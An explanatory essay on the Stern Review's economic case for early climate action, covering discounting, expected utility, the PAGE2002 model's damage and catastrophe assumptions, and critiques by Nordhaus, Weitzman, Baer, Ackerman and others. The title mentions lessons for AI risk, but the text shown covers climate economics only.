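# The Stern Review's case for early action on climate risk: its argument, its critics and its lessons for AI risk

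## What the Review was and the argument it made

The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change is a report to the British government on the likely cost of global warming and how much it is worth paying to limit it. Nicholas Stern, then a government economist, led the work, and the Treasury published it on 30 October 2006. He concluded that large cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, begun at once, would cost far less than the damage they would prevent. Most economists who had studied the question had advised starting with small cuts, and many of them disputed his reasoning, above all how he weighed distant and uncertain harm against immediate costs.

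Gordon Brown, then Chancellor of the Exchequer (Britain's finance minister), announced on 19 July 2005 that he had asked Stern for a major review of the economics of climate change. The Cabinet Office and the Treasury were to run it jointly, according to IEMA's call-for-evidence notice, *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2005). Stern was to report to Brown and the Prime Minister, Tony Blair, by autumn 2006.

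Stern was an academic specialist in taxation and economic development until 1993. He later served as chief economist of the World Bank and second permanent secretary of the Treasury, and by 2006 he headed the Government Economic Service. Ackerman (2007), in *Debating Climate Economics*, a report for Friends of the Earth, saw nothing in that background to suggest that Stern would take a radically new approach.

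The Review runs to nearly 700 pages. The first half covers the economic impacts of warming and the economics of stabilising greenhouse gases in the atmosphere (*Stern Review*, Part I). The second half covers policy, including how to manage the move to a low-carbon economy and how societies can adapt to warming that nobody can now prevent. Economists disputed a much smaller part of it. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman placed the Review's analytical core in Chapter 6, on modelling the impacts (Weitzman (2007), *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*). The Yale economist William Nordhaus had responded within weeks of publication. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, called it an impressive synthesis with little new science or economics, and objected that the government had published it without asking independent experts to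 appraise its methods.

Stern's main recommendation was that governments stabilise the concentration of greenhouse gases between 450 and 550 ppm CO2e (parts per million of carbon dioxide equivalent, a measure of all greenhouse gases together). The concentration was about 280 ppm before the Industrial Revolution. By 2006 it was 430 ppm, only 20 ppm below the lower end of Stern's range, according to the Treasury's press notice, which survives in Resilience's *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*. Weitzman reckoned that even the upper end required emissions to fall by about 3 per cent every year, starting more or less immediately, and that it would hold expected warming to about 2°C a century later and about 3°C in the long run. To bring about the cuts, Stern wanted comparable carbon prices around the world, so that firms and households everywhere would pay for the harm their emissions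 do, and Nordhaus agreed with him on such pricing.

### The argument in outline

Reduced to its premises, the economic case for the target runs as follows.

1. Under business as usual, where governments take no new action to cut emissions, warming risks very large losses, which Stern put at the equivalent of 5 to 20 per cent of consumption.
2. The way to weigh those risks is by expected utility, which means averaging people's welfare over all the possible outcomes, each according to its probability.
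3. The welfare of future people counts almost as much as that of people alive today. Stern marked it down by only 0.1 per cent a year, to allow for the chance of human extinction.
4. Cutting emissions far enough to stabilise the concentration costs about 1 per cent of GDP a year.
5. Strong early action therefore pays, because it costs much less than the losses it avoids.

Stern wrote that emissions over the coming decades could create risks of disruption, later this century and in the next, comparable to "the great wars and economic depression" of 1900 to 1950.

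The argument needs its middle premises because the costs come long before the benefits. A planner who averages over all outcomes has to include a small chance of ruin, which a planner who looked only at the most likely outcome could overlook. If the welfare of people in 2150 counted for very little, even severe losses in that year could not justify paying 1 per cent of GDP in 2010.

Stern argued that action had to come early because greenhouse gases accumulate and temperatures keep rising long after the emissions that drive them. Weitzman noted that at the rate of emissions in the mid-2000s, the concentration would reach 550 ppm CO2e in about half a century, after which the world would have more or less permanently lost its chance of holding eventual warming to about 3°C. A government that waited for the damage to appear would therefore be left with worse options.

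The five steps simplify the Review's argument. Weitzman found the link between its computer model and its policy advice "elusive", and he pointed out that much of the text outside chapter 6 makes a looser case, through stories and examples of extreme outcomes that are hard to quantify. Stern judged that letting concentrations pass 550 ppm was too dangerous. He thought this judgement stood without the modelling, which he treated as useful support. The looser case therefore has to be assessed separately from the calculation.

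### What most economists had advised

Before 2006, the usual advice was to cut emissions modestly in the near term and sharply in the medium and long term, a pattern Nordhaus named the "climate-policy ramp". He argued that in a world where capital is productive, the best investments today are mostly in equipment, technology and education, including research on low-carbon energy, and that it becomes efficient to shift more investment into cutting emissions as societies grow richer over the coming decades. David Kelly and Charles Kolstad surveyed the models in 1999 and reported a consensus that "modest controls are generally optimal", given calibrated interest rates and low future growth. Robert Mendelsohn, writing for the Cato Institute in the winter of 2006, likewise said that efficient policy would slow climate change this century without stopping it.

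The emissions cuts that economic models recommended before the Review were very modest. *Nordhaus, Stern, and Garnaut* (Howes, Jotzo and Wyrwoll, 2011) describes the optimal policy in *Warming the World*, a 2000 book by Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. Under that policy, industrial emissions of carbon dioxide nearly double over the century and end it only 11 per cent below business as usual. The carbon price starts at about $2.40 a tonne of carbon dioxide. The policy lowers warming in 2105 from 2.5°C to 2.4°C, and the eventual peak from 4.6°C to 4.4°C. Other modellers reached similar results. Richard Tol found in 1997 that the best policy would reduce warming by 2100 from around 4°C to between 3.6°C and 3.9°C. In 1995, Alan Manne and Richard Richels found that the best policy would lead to a carbon dioxide concentration of roughly 750 ppm in 2100, compared with 800 ppm if nothing were done.

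Part of the explanation is that these economists did not expect warming to do much harm to the world economy. In Nordhaus's model of 2000, as Howes and colleagues report, 2.6°C of warming in 2105 reduces world GDP by about 1.4 per cent, and 3.9°C a century later reduces it by about 3.5 per cent. These losses are small compared with the growth the model projects over one or two hundred years, even though the estimates include some allowance for catastrophe and for harm outside markets.

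The economist William Cline had dissented before Stern, arguing for stronger action in 1992, and Nordhaus saw Cline's book as an early precursor of the Review. The gradualists also thought governments should act. Nordhaus judged Stern's results "fundamentally correct in sign if not in size", but disagreed about how much to cut emissions and how soon.

### Discounting, expected utility and the models

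Both camps worked with the same small set of tools. The figures in the examples below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

The **present value** of a future sum is the amount that is worth the same today. If money safely invested grows by 3 per cent a year, £52 invested now becomes about £1,000 in a hundred years, so a loss of £1,000 a century from now has a present value of about £52 (£1,000 ÷ 1.03^100). On this reckoning, spending £100 today to prevent that loss would be wasteful, because the same £100 invested would more than cover it.

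The 3 per cent in that sum is the **discount rate**, the yearly rate at which an extra unit of future consumption loses value relative to a unit now. Small changes in the rate have large effects over long periods because they compound. The £1,000 loss has a present value of about £370 at 1 per cent, but less than £8 at 5 per cent. A planner using the lower rate should therefore be willing to pay nearly fifty times as much to avoid the same damage.

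Where does the rate come from? Economists usually break it down with the **Ramsey equation**, named after Frank Ramsey, who published a mathematical theory of saving in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The pure rate of time preference, δ, discounts future welfare solely for being in the future. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. An extra pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

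If a person consumes an amount c, the welfare from one more pound is proportional to 1/c^η. As c grows at rate g, that welfare shrinks at rate ηg, so an extra pound is worth less to our descendants because they will be richer. Welfare is also discounted at rate δ solely because it comes later, which makes the total discount rate δ + ηg. With δ at 1 per cent, η at 1.5 and g at 2 per cent, the discount rate is 1 + (1.5 × 2), or 4 per cent. Setting δ at zero and η at 2 also gives 4 per cent. An economist who observes a 4 per cent return in the market therefore cannot tell from that alone how much weight people give to future welfare.

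Nordhaus calls δ "the social discount rate", but other writers often use that phrase for r, which can mislead readers. A person can set δ at zero, counting every generation's welfare equally, and still discount future money heavily because future people will probably be richer. If they turn out to be poorer, g is negative and that part of the discount rate raises the value placed on future money.

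**Expected utility** applies the same idea to risk. Imagine a society with a 90 per cent chance of consuming 100 units and a 10 per cent chance of consuming only 50. Average consumption is 95, which is 5 units less than if there were no risk. But each unit lost in the bad outcome matters more, because people there have less. Averaging welfare instead of consumption makes the gamble only as good as a certain 93.3 units if η is 1, or 90.9 if η is 2. The loss from the same risk is then 6.7 or 9.1 units instead of 5. Nearly everyone in the dispute over the Review accepted this method, but it is awkward that the single number η has to represent three attitudes: to risk, to inequality between people alive today, and to inequality between generations. Raising η gives a possible disaster more weight, but it also raises the discount rate in a growing economy.

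An **integrated assessment model** is a computer model that combines these pieces with a simplified account of the climate. It calculates emissions from economic growth, warming from emissions, and the monetary value of damage from warming. For example, a world economy of $50 trillion that grows by 2 per cent a year reaches about $362 trillion in a century. If damage, as a percentage of GDP, equals 0.3 times the square of the warming in degrees, it is 2.7 per cent at 3°C and 1.2 per cent at 2°C. A policy that holds warming to 2°C instead of 3°C then saves 1.5 per cent of GDP, or about $5.4 trillion, that year. That saving is worth about $108 billion today if discounted at 4 per cent a year, or $750 billion at 2 per cent.

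A real model repeats this for every year and many possible policies, and can search for the path with the greatest total welfare. Howes and colleagues observe that this requires heavy simplification. Nordhaus's model, for instance, represents all the effects of climate change on an economy with one smooth damage curve. Stern's team made its own estimates with PAGE2002, a model built by Chris Hope. According to the Treasury's press notice, they chose it because it allows a rigorous statistical treatment of risk and uncertainty, so they could estimate losses across a range of possible climates.

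## How the Review reached losses of 5 to 20 per cent

The range of 5 to 20 per cent comes from Chapter 6 of the Review. According to *Some thoughts on the damage estimates presented in the Stern Review* (Yohe, 2006), Simon Dietz of Stern's team derived the estimates from PAGE2002. The model simulates two centuries of warming and damage a thousand times. The team subtracted the damage in each run from projected consumption, converted consumption into welfare, and averaged the welfare across all the runs. It then calculated the steadily growing path of consumption that would give the same welfare as that average. The published percentages are the gap between this path and the equivalent path for a world without climate change.

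### A thousand simulated futures

The PAGE model (Policy Analysis of the Greenhouse Effect) dates from 1991. *The Marginal Impact of CO2 from PAGE2002* (Hope 2006) describes the version that Stern's team used. The model is small, with eight world regions and ten time steps between the start of the century and 2200. *Calculating the Social Cost of Carbon* (Hope and Newbery 2007) defends the model's simple equations on the grounds that their results come close to those of the most complex climate simulations, and that every part of the subject is deeply uncertain anyway.

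Stern's team took its figures for emissions, population and economic growth from A2, a high-emissions scenario published by the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The model uses the emissions to calculate how greenhouse gases build up and how much extra heat they trap. It then calculates a temperature for each region and date, allowing for the cooling effect of sulphate pollution and the slow warming of land and ocean. Finally, it expresses the harm from that warming as a percentage of the region's GDP.

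Thirty-one of the inputs have a triangular distribution, defined by a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. The probability rises in a straight line from the minimum to the most likely value, then falls in a straight line to the maximum. Every run draws one value for each input. One run may combine a climate that responds strongly to carbon dioxide with an economy that suffers little from heat, while another may combine a strong response with heavy economic damage.

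The team took its ranges from published studies, many of which gave only a best guess. The spread of results therefore reflects disagreement between researchers better than each researcher's own uncertainty. Dietz, Hope and colleagues (2007) conceded this in their reply to critics, *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)*.

The team repeated the exercise for two climate scenarios. The baseline scenario follows the conclusions of the IPCC's 2001 report. The high scenario adds natural feedbacks that later research had begun to quantify, such as forests and soils absorbing less carbon as they warm. These feedbacks raise average warming in 2100 by only 0.4°C.

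For each climate scenario, the Review included as many as three kinds of damage. Market damage affects goods and services that have a price, such as when heat reduces harvests. Non-market damage covers health and ecosystems, and is also expressed in money in the model. The third kind is the risk of catastrophe, a chance of a sudden, large loss of output once warming passes an uncertain threshold.

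All these losses already account for adaptation. Dietz and colleagues reported that adaptation removes 90 per cent of market damage in rich regions and 50 per cent in poor ones, along with a quarter of non-market damage everywhere. The remaining losses are modest for most of this century. In *Did the Stern Review underestimate US and global climate damages?*, Ackerman, Stanton and colleagues (2009) used the yearly figures for the baseline climate scenario and found an average loss of 2.2 per cent of world GDP in 2100. Non-market damage made up 1.4 points of this, market damage 0.6 and catastrophe 0.3 (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). The loss was 0.4 per cent in the United States and 3.0 per cent in the countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

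### From damage to welfare

The team assumed that people save a fixed share of their income, so a 3 per cent loss of GDP is also a 3 per cent loss of consumption. It then measured welfare as the logarithm of global consumption per head, which is equivalent to setting η at 1.

With logarithmic welfare, a given percentage loss does a person the same harm however rich they are. A 10 per cent loss in 2200 does as much harm per person as a 10 per cent loss today, even if people in 2200 are many times richer. Only the pure rate of time preference reduces the weight of the later loss, by just 0.1 per cent a year. Hope and Newbery calculated that, on these assumptions, an 11 per cent gain for one person in a hundred years makes up for a 10 per cent cut for one person now.

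The Review also weights each year's welfare by the number of people alive, and the A2 scenario, extended to 2200, has a world population of about 21.5 billion. Dietz and colleagues estimated that 40 per cent less population growth, with the same emissions, would reduce a total loss of 11 per cent by about 4 percentage points.

The Review does not use a single discount rate, because consumption grows at a different speed in each run of its model. The rate averages about 1.4 per cent a year, the sum of 0.1 per cent for δ and average consumption growth of 1.3 per cent.

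The team then averages the welfare totals from all the runs, which gives bad runs more weight than averaging consumption would.

### The balanced growth equivalent

An average of logarithms is hard for a finance minister to interpret, so the team converted it back into money. They used the balanced growth equivalent, a measure that Stern and the economist James Mirrlees had introduced in 1972. It is the steadily growing consumption path that is worth as much as the uncertain one.

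An invented example shows how the method works. Suppose a society lasts for two generations, gives them equal weight, and measures welfare by the natural logarithm of consumption. Without climate change, the first generation consumes 100 and the second consumes 200. With climate change, the first still consumes 100, but the second has an equal chance of consuming 200 or only 120.

| | First generation | Second generation |
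|---|---|---|
| No climate change | 100 | 200 |
| Climate change, lucky outcome | 100 | 200 |
| Climate change, unlucky outcome | 100 | 120 |
| Balanced growth equivalent | 88 | 176 |

Expected welfare under climate change is 4.61 for the first generation plus the average of 5.30 and 4.79 for the second, or 9.65 in total. A path that starts at 88 and doubles to 176 gives the same total. That path is 12 per cent below the path without climate change in both generations, so an economist could describe the damage as a loss of 12 per cent, now and forever.

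Yet the first generation loses nothing, and the second loses 20 per cent on average. The calculation spreads this late and uncertain loss evenly over everyone. The uncertainty also makes the equivalent loss larger. If the second generation were certain to consume 160, the average of its two outcomes, the equivalent loss would be 10.6 per cent.

The Review did the same with a thousand runs and an endless future, using a path that grows by 1.3 per cent a year.

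### The results

Stern (2006), in *The Economics of Climate Change*, a set of slides dated nine days after publication, presented these losses, as percentages of current consumption per head:

| Climate | Damage counted | Mean | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Market and catastrophe | 5.0 | 0.6 | 12.3 |
| Baseline | Market, catastrophe and non-market | 10.9 | 2.2 | 27.4 |
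| High | Market and catastrophe | 6.9 | 0.9 | 16.5 |
| High | Market, catastrophe and non-market | 14.4 | 2.7 | 32.6 |

Non-market damage adds the most to the estimated loss, almost 6 percentage points in the baseline climate and more in the high one. By comparison, leaving out the risk of catastrophe lowers the 10.9 per cent figure by 2.9 points, according to Dietz and colleagues. Non-market damage is also among the hardest to value. Yohe noted that the modellers started from a range of 0 to 1.5 per cent of GDP at 2.5°C of warming and extended it to higher temperatures.

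Much of the loss comes from averaging over many possible outcomes. When Dietz and colleagues ran the model once, with every input at its most likely value, the loss fell from about 11 per cent to little more than 3, a drop of 7.6 points. Some of that drop would occur even for a planner who did not mind risk, because a single run at the most likely values leaves out the unusually bad outcomes that raise the average. Yohe came closer to isolating aversion to risk by valuing the average path of consumption instead of averaging the welfare of all the paths. His approximate method gave losses of 4.0 per cent where the Review had 5.0, and 10.7 where it had 14.4. On those figures, aversion to risk accounts for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the loss.

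The table stops at 14.4 per cent because the model did not produce the figure of 20. The team used average consumption for the whole world, so its welfare calculation ignored that warming does most harm in poor countries, where each lost dollar matters more. In PAGE projections that Hope and Newbery published, average income in 2200 is about 27 per cent lower in India than it would be without climate change, but only 10 per cent lower in the OECD even at the 95th percentile of damage.

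Stern's team had no chance to model the regions separately when giving poor regions more weight, so it estimated the effect, which raised the total to about 20 per cent. Dietz and colleagues later estimated that the weighting added 6 percentage points to their central case of 11 per cent, and called the 6-point figure a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The 20 per cent figure is therefore the most pessimistic of the four modelled cases plus a rough adjustment.

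### Why "now and forever" misleads

The Review's summary said that the costs and risks of inaction would be equivalent to losing at least 5 per cent of global GDP each year, "now and forever", and that counting a wider range of impacts could raise this to 20 per cent or more. Readers who miss the word "equivalent" may think the Review is describing an economy that is already 5 per cent smaller than it should be.

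The simulated losses start small and grow over time. In the case behind the 5 per cent figure, which combines the baseline climate with market damage and catastrophe risk, the mean loss is 0.2 per cent in 2060, 0.9 per cent in 2100 and 5.3 per cent in 2200. The reported loss is more than five times the mean loss in 2100. Yohe pointed out that nobody was claiming that climate change had cut consumption by 5 or 20 per cent in 2006.

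The model projects that people in 2200 will be much richer than people today, even after climate damage. Consumption per head that grows by 1.3 per cent a year is about 13 times higher after two centuries, and a loss of 5.3 per cent still leaves it more than 12 times higher. Even in India, at the 95th percentile of damage, Hope and Newbery found incomes in 2200 more than five times their 2001 level, though 69 per cent lower than without climate change. Such a loss would be enormous, but it is relative to a far richer future, which is not what most people picture when they hear of an economy shrinking by a fifth.

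The range from 5 to 20 per cent reflects how many kinds of harm the team chose to include, and is a poor guide to how uncertain any one estimate is. The figure in "at least 5 per cent" is a mean, and in one run out of twenty the loss in that case was below 0.6 per cent. Losses could also be higher than 20 per cent. In the most pessimistic case, one run in twenty exceeded 32.6 per cent, before any extra weight for poor regions.

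Hope, who built the model, wrote with David Newbery that the balanced growth equivalent had "certainly caught the headlines" but was "not a particularly useful guide to policy". Ackerman and colleagues, including Hope, called the measure logical and informative. They still reported their own results as damage in the year 2100, because few readers know the measure and it is not directly comparable with the results of other models.

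### The centuries after 2200

PAGE2002 stops in 2200, but the Review discounted future welfare at only 0.1 per cent a year, so the centuries after that carry too much weight to leave out. The Review therefore assumed that the percentage loss in 2200 would last forever, while population stayed level and consumption per head went on growing by 1.3 per cent a year.

Dietz and colleagues explained that, in effect, emissions fall in 2200 to the amount the Earth can naturally absorb, and the damage stops getting worse. This assumption makes the infinite sum simpler to calculate. It is optimistic in that continued growth in emissions after 2200 would make the total much higher, but it also gives people no chance to recover. A society that is 5.3 per cent worse off in 2200 is still 5.3 per cent worse off in 3200, regardless of what it invents in between.

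Yohe estimated that 52 to 57 per cent of the total loss lies after 2200, depending on the case, and that the share would fall to 16 to 19 per cent if δ were 1 per cent. The Review's published figures point to an even larger share. With logarithmic welfare and a level population, the weight of a given percentage loss shrinks by 0.1 per cent a year, so the years after 2200 carry about 82 per cent of the total weight. A 5.3 per cent loss in those years contributes about 4.3 percentage points to the equivalent loss. If losses before 2200 follow straight lines between the published values for 2060, 2100 and 2200, they add only about 0.3 points.

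By this calculation, more than nine-tenths of the loss occurs after 2200, when the model ends. The total is about 4.6 per cent, close to the 5.0 per cent that the Review reported, and aversion to risk can account for the difference. The 5 per cent loss "now and forever" is therefore close to the loss projected for 2200, reduced slightly to account for smaller losses before then.

The same happens in the invented society. Suppose it lasts ten generations instead of two, consumption keeps doubling, and the second generation's good or bad luck continues to the end. The equivalent loss rises from 12 per cent to about 20 per cent, although the first generation still loses nothing.

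### The damage exponent

If the loss in 2200 settles most of the answer, a great deal depends on how quickly damage grows at temperatures well above any that people have experienced. Dietz and colleagues gave a simplified version of the formula for gradual damage:

d = β × (T / 2.5)^γ

Here d is the share of income lost, T is the warming in degrees Celsius above the pre-industrial level, and β is the loss at 2.5°C. The exponent γ controls how steeply damage rises with warming. If β is 1 per cent, 5°C of warming costs 2 per cent of income when γ is 1, about 2.5 per cent when γ is 1.3, and 8 per cent when γ is 3. Below 2.5°C, a higher exponent gives a smaller loss. At 2°C the loss is about 0.75 per cent when γ is 1.3 and about 0.5 per cent when γ is 3.

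The model draws the exponent γ from a triangular distribution with a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 1.3 and a maximum of 3. The mean is about 1.8. The distribution is skewed to the right, so 85 per cent of the draws exceed the most likely value, though fewer than a third exceed 2. The range spans the assumptions in earlier studies, which were themselves based on little evidence. Ackerman and colleagues found "essentially no evidence bearing directly on the value of this exponent" and thought 1.3 "almost timid" as a most likely value.

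In a sensitivity test for the Review, Stern's team tried higher exponents. The lowest of the four estimates rose from 5.0 to 6.0 per cent, while the highest rose from 14.4 to 21.9 per cent. The lowest rose less because much of it comes from catastrophe risk, which the exponent does not affect. The highest also includes non-market damage, which rises with the exponent, and it uses the high-climate scenario, where greater warming increases the exponent's effect.

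Dietz and colleagues went further and fixed the exponent at 3 in every run. This raised their central estimate by 23.3 percentage points, from about 11 per cent to about 34 per cent, the largest effect of any change they quantified. Raising δ to 1.5 per cent lowered the estimate by 7.8 points, and raising η to 2 lowered it by 7.5.

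## What counted as catastrophe in the model

The damage exponent governs harm that grows smoothly with warming. The Review also warned of abrupt harm, such as the loss of the Greenland ice sheet, and compared the disruption ahead with the world wars and the Depression. Its model, PAGE2002, included nothing on that scale. Dietz, Hope and Patmore (2007), in *Some Economics of 'Dangerous' Climate Change*, noted that no integrated assessment model yet covered conflict or migration explicitly. PAGE2002 did have a separate component for catastrophe, but it was modest.

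### The formula

Dietz and colleagues wrote the catastrophe component as

loss = ζ × θ × (T − T*)

Here T is warming above the pre-industrial level and T* is the threshold at which a catastrophe becomes possible. The chance of one rises by θ for each further degree, and ζ is the share of GDP lost if it happens. Below the threshold the loss is zero. Each run draws all three values from triangular distributions:

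| | Minimum | Most likely | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, T* | 2°C | 5°C | 8°C |
| Added chance per degree, θ | 1 point | 10 points | 20 points |
| Loss of GDP, ζ | 5% | 10% | 20% |

At the most likely parameter values, 7°C of warming brings a 20 per cent chance of losing 10 per cent of GDP. The formula multiplies the two, so the run records a loss of 2 per cent of GDP. Every run uses an expected loss calculated this way instead of simulating whether the catastrophe happens.

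In the baseline climate, mean warming reaches 7.4°C in 2200. With each of the three inputs at its mean, that implies roughly a 25 per cent chance of losing 12 per cent of GDP, or an average loss of 2.9 per cent. In the Review's own results, adding the risk of catastrophe raised the mean loss in 2200 by a similar amount, from 2.2 per cent with market damage alone to 5.3 per cent.

The catastrophe component more than doubled the loss in the year that matters most to the total. But the model caps the loss from a catastrophe at 20 per cent of GDP, however hot the world becomes. A loss of that size would still leave people in 2200 about ten times as rich as in 2001.

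### Where the numbers came from

The Review took its approach from *Warming the World*, by Nordhaus and Boyer, who were the first to build the risk of catastrophe into the core of a climate-economy model. Paul Baer, in *The worth of an ice-sheet* (2007), traced the numbers to a survey of experts that Nordhaus published in 1994. Dietz and colleagues instead cited the IPCC's 2001 report. They called the formula "a genuine guesstimate" and conceded that the report had some evidence on the threshold but almost none on the chance or size of the loss.

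Nordhaus had asked 19 people from the natural sciences, social sciences, technology and economics about three warming scenarios: 3°C by 2090, 6°C by 2175, and 6°C by 2090. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999) report in *Climate Change Policy* that the natural scientists expected far more damage to the world economy than the mainstream economists did, with environmental economists in between. Two respondents put the loss from 3°C below 0.3 per cent of world output, and two put it above 15 per cent. When Roughgarden and Schneider ran Nordhaus's model with the spread of published estimates and survey answers, the best carbon tax was usually much higher than his, though occasionally lower.

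The survey also included a question about a "high-consequence outcome", defined as a lasting loss of at least 25 per cent of world output. The largest catastrophe that PAGE2002 could sample fell below that threshold.

### The run left out of the headline

One of the Review's runs, labelled "high+", came closer to matching the severity of its language. With all three kinds of damage counted, the mean loss in 2200 was 11.3 per cent in the baseline climate and 13.8 per cent in the high one. The "high+" run assumed a climate that responds more strongly still, which raised the mean loss to 24.4 per cent.

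Stern's team regarded this run as speculative and kept it out of the headline range. Including it would have changed the range considerably. The run has a loss of 24.4 per cent in 2200, and about 82 per cent of the weight falls after that year, so the equivalent loss would be more than 20 per cent even without extra weight for poor regions.

The team had reason to be cautious about the high scenario, because scientists had only begun to quantify the feedbacks that could drive such warming. But it included the catastrophe formula, for which it had little better evidence. Dietz and colleagues also acknowledged that the high scenario's warming was well within the extremes found in a synthesis of eleven studies.

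### The price of an ice sheet

Baer was among the readers who thought the Review too mild. He started from a chart in its executive summary that uses coloured arrows to mark the temperatures at which various harms set in. The arrow for irreversible melting of the Greenland ice sheet starts at about 1.5°C, is orange at 2°C and turns red by 3°C. Complete melting would raise sea level by six or seven metres, perhaps over many hundreds of years.

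Baer found that the model had no separate probability or value for the ice sheet, only a single catastrophe estimate that covered it and every other abrupt change. In a published plot of a thousand PAGE2002 runs, catastrophe losses were effectively zero up to about 3°C of warming and never exceeded about 3 per cent of output until warming was close to 4.5°C.

Only about one run in eighteen draws a catastrophe threshold below 3°C, and in those runs 3°C of warming is barely past the threshold. The catastrophe loss at 3°C, averaged over all runs, is therefore about 0.02 per cent of GDP. In a world economy of $50 trillion, that is about $11 billion a year for all ice sheets, monsoons and ocean currents combined.

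The Review estimates that holding greenhouse gases at 450 ppm CO2e leaves a roughly 20 per cent chance of warming above 3°C, and that holding them at 550 ppm leaves a 50 per cent chance. Baer argued that Stern could not treat 450 ppm as the lowest target worth paying for when his model gave almost no value to the harm a lower target might prevent.

He expected economists to object that people who valued the ice sheet so highly would already be behaving differently. He replied that a society has to decide what an ice sheet is worth, and cannot infer this from past behaviour when the loss is unlike anything people have experienced. That argument depends on ethics and will not persuade everyone, but the complaint about the model does not rely on it. A chart that shows a serious danger at 3°C and a formula that assigns it almost no cost cannot both be right, unless the melting is so slow that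 its costs hardly count. The Review could not easily make that defence, because it gave most of the weight to the centuries after 2200.

Nothing in this weakens the case for early cuts. It suggests only that the calculation could not show where they should stop.

### Lower thresholds and US damage

Ackerman and colleagues reached a similar view by comparing Stern's US figures with a separate estimate. Frank Ackerman and Elizabeth Stanton were estimating the cost of climate change to the United States and had planned to use the US figures from Stern's runs, but these were surprisingly small. Their own total for hurricane damage, homes lost to the rising sea, energy costs and water supply was 1.8 per cent of US GDP by 2100, while Stern's runs gave 0.4 per cent for all damage.

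With Hope and Stephane Alberth, they changed the settings of PAGE2002 and ran it 5,000 times. They first removed the assumed adaptation, so that the results showed all the harm that either adaptation or emissions cuts would have to deal with. Next they lowered the threshold for catastrophe to a range of 2 to 4°C, with 3°C most likely, because much of the discussion of ice sheets, including the Review's own, placed the danger well below 5°C. They doubled the most likely increase in the chance of catastrophe to 20 points per degree, and raised the most likely damage exponent from 1.3 to 2.25. The results are annual losses in 2100, as percentages of GDP:

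| Version of the model | United States, all damage | World, all damage | World, catastrophe only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern's settings, mean | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| No adaptation, mean | 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| All changes, mean | 1.5 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| All changes, 83rd percentile | 2.6 | 10.8 | 4.8 |
| All changes, 95th percentile | 4.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 |

In their abstract, Ackerman and colleagues compare Stern's 2.2 per cent with 10.8 per cent, but the first figure is a mean and the second is the 83rd percentile, which they chose as the upper end of what the IPCC calls "likely". Mean world damage rises from 2.2 to 6.4 per cent. Some of the rise comes from assuming no adaptation, which they did not offer as a forecast. More than half comes from catastrophe, even though they left its size unchanged and altered only when it becomes possible and how fast its probability rises.

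The new settings were also judgements, because no one had measured the chance of catastrophe per degree in either 2006 or 2009. The American comparison is harder to dismiss, because it uses evidence from outside the model. Even at the 83rd percentile, with all the changes, PAGE2002's estimate of market damage in the United States was 0.6 per cent of GDP, a third of what the two researchers had found in four sectors.

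### Risk compared with discounting

Most of the Review's critics blamed its large damage figures on its low discount rate. Dietz and colleagues used the same model to ask how much depended instead on the treatment of risk. They valued the same future in four ways, holding δ at 0.1 per cent and η at 1, and expressed each result as a balanced growth equivalent loss:

| Method | Baseline climate (%) | High climate (%) |
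|---|---|---|
| Every input at its most likely value | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Every input at its mean | 8.0 | 11.0 |
| Welfare of average consumption | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| Average welfare over all runs | 11.1 | 14.7 |

In the baseline climate, the difference between the first and last rows is almost as large as the effect of raising δ to 1.5 per cent, which supports the claim that risk can matter as much as discounting. But risk aversion, shown by the difference between the last two rows, adds only 0.7 points in the baseline climate and 2.0 in the high climate.

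It adds so little because the Review set η at 1, the lowest degree of risk aversion in the tests. A higher η can make catastrophe count for much more. Suppose a society has one chance in a thousand of losing 99 per cent of its consumption. To remove that risk, it should give up about 0.5 per cent of its consumption if η is 1 and about 70 per cent if η is 3.

In the high-climate reruns, raising η from 1 to 2 cut the estimated loss from 14.7 to 7.4 per cent, because it raised the discount rate. Raising η to 3 brought the estimate back up to 13.2 per cent. This average across runs was far above the 95th percentile of 5.3 per cent, so fewer than one run in twenty accounted for most of it.

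The team also varied the catastrophe settings one at a time in the baseline climate. With η at 1, lowering the threshold from 8°C to 2°C raised the estimate from 7.3 to 13.6 per cent, and increasing the loss from 5 to 20 per cent of GDP raised it from 7.9 to 12.9 per cent. With η at 3, a loss of 10 per cent of GDP gave an estimate of 1.7 per cent, while a loss of 20 per cent gave 39.5 per cent. Doubling the loss can hardly explain that increase by itself, so presumably gradual damage had already taken most of what people had in a handful of runs.

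These figures depend partly on the modellers' decision to cap total damage at 99 per cent of world output. Without a cap, a steep damage curve can produce damage greater than total output. They expected the cap to affect only one or two runs of the high-climate scenario. In the one-in-a-thousand example, though, lowering the cap to 90 per cent would reduce the sacrifice from 70 per cent of consumption to less than 5 per cent.

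Discounting still matters because the damage in the worst runs comes after 2100, so a higher δ shrinks it too. With the exponent and η both at 3, the baseline estimate was 51.9 per cent when δ was 0.1 per cent and 13.1 per cent when δ was 1.5 per cent. Dietz and colleagues thought that even 13.1 per cent would justify holding greenhouse gases to a low concentration. But they accepted that distant dangers almost always need a low δ to count for much, and the 13.1 per cent estimate depends on two extreme settings at once.

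### Three meanings of catastrophe

In the dispute over the Review, "catastrophic" had at least three meanings. *Incorporating catastrophic climate change into policy analysis* (2014) observes that public discussion often treats catastrophic impacts as a single kind of event.

In PAGE2002, catastrophe meant a large but bounded loss of up to a fifth of GDP in a much richer world. Baer, Ackerman and Stanton mostly argued about this kind of catastrophe, saying that the model should have it start sooner and cost more. Better evidence about ice sheets or harvests could in principle settle much of that argument.

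With a **fat tail**, extreme outcomes stay likely enough to dominate the average, and no one can say with confidence where the losses stop. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) made this the centre of its own case for worrying about the climate. The model's 20 per cent ceiling on catastrophic losses rules out a fat tail for that component, and its 99 per cent cap on all damage rules one out for the model as a whole.

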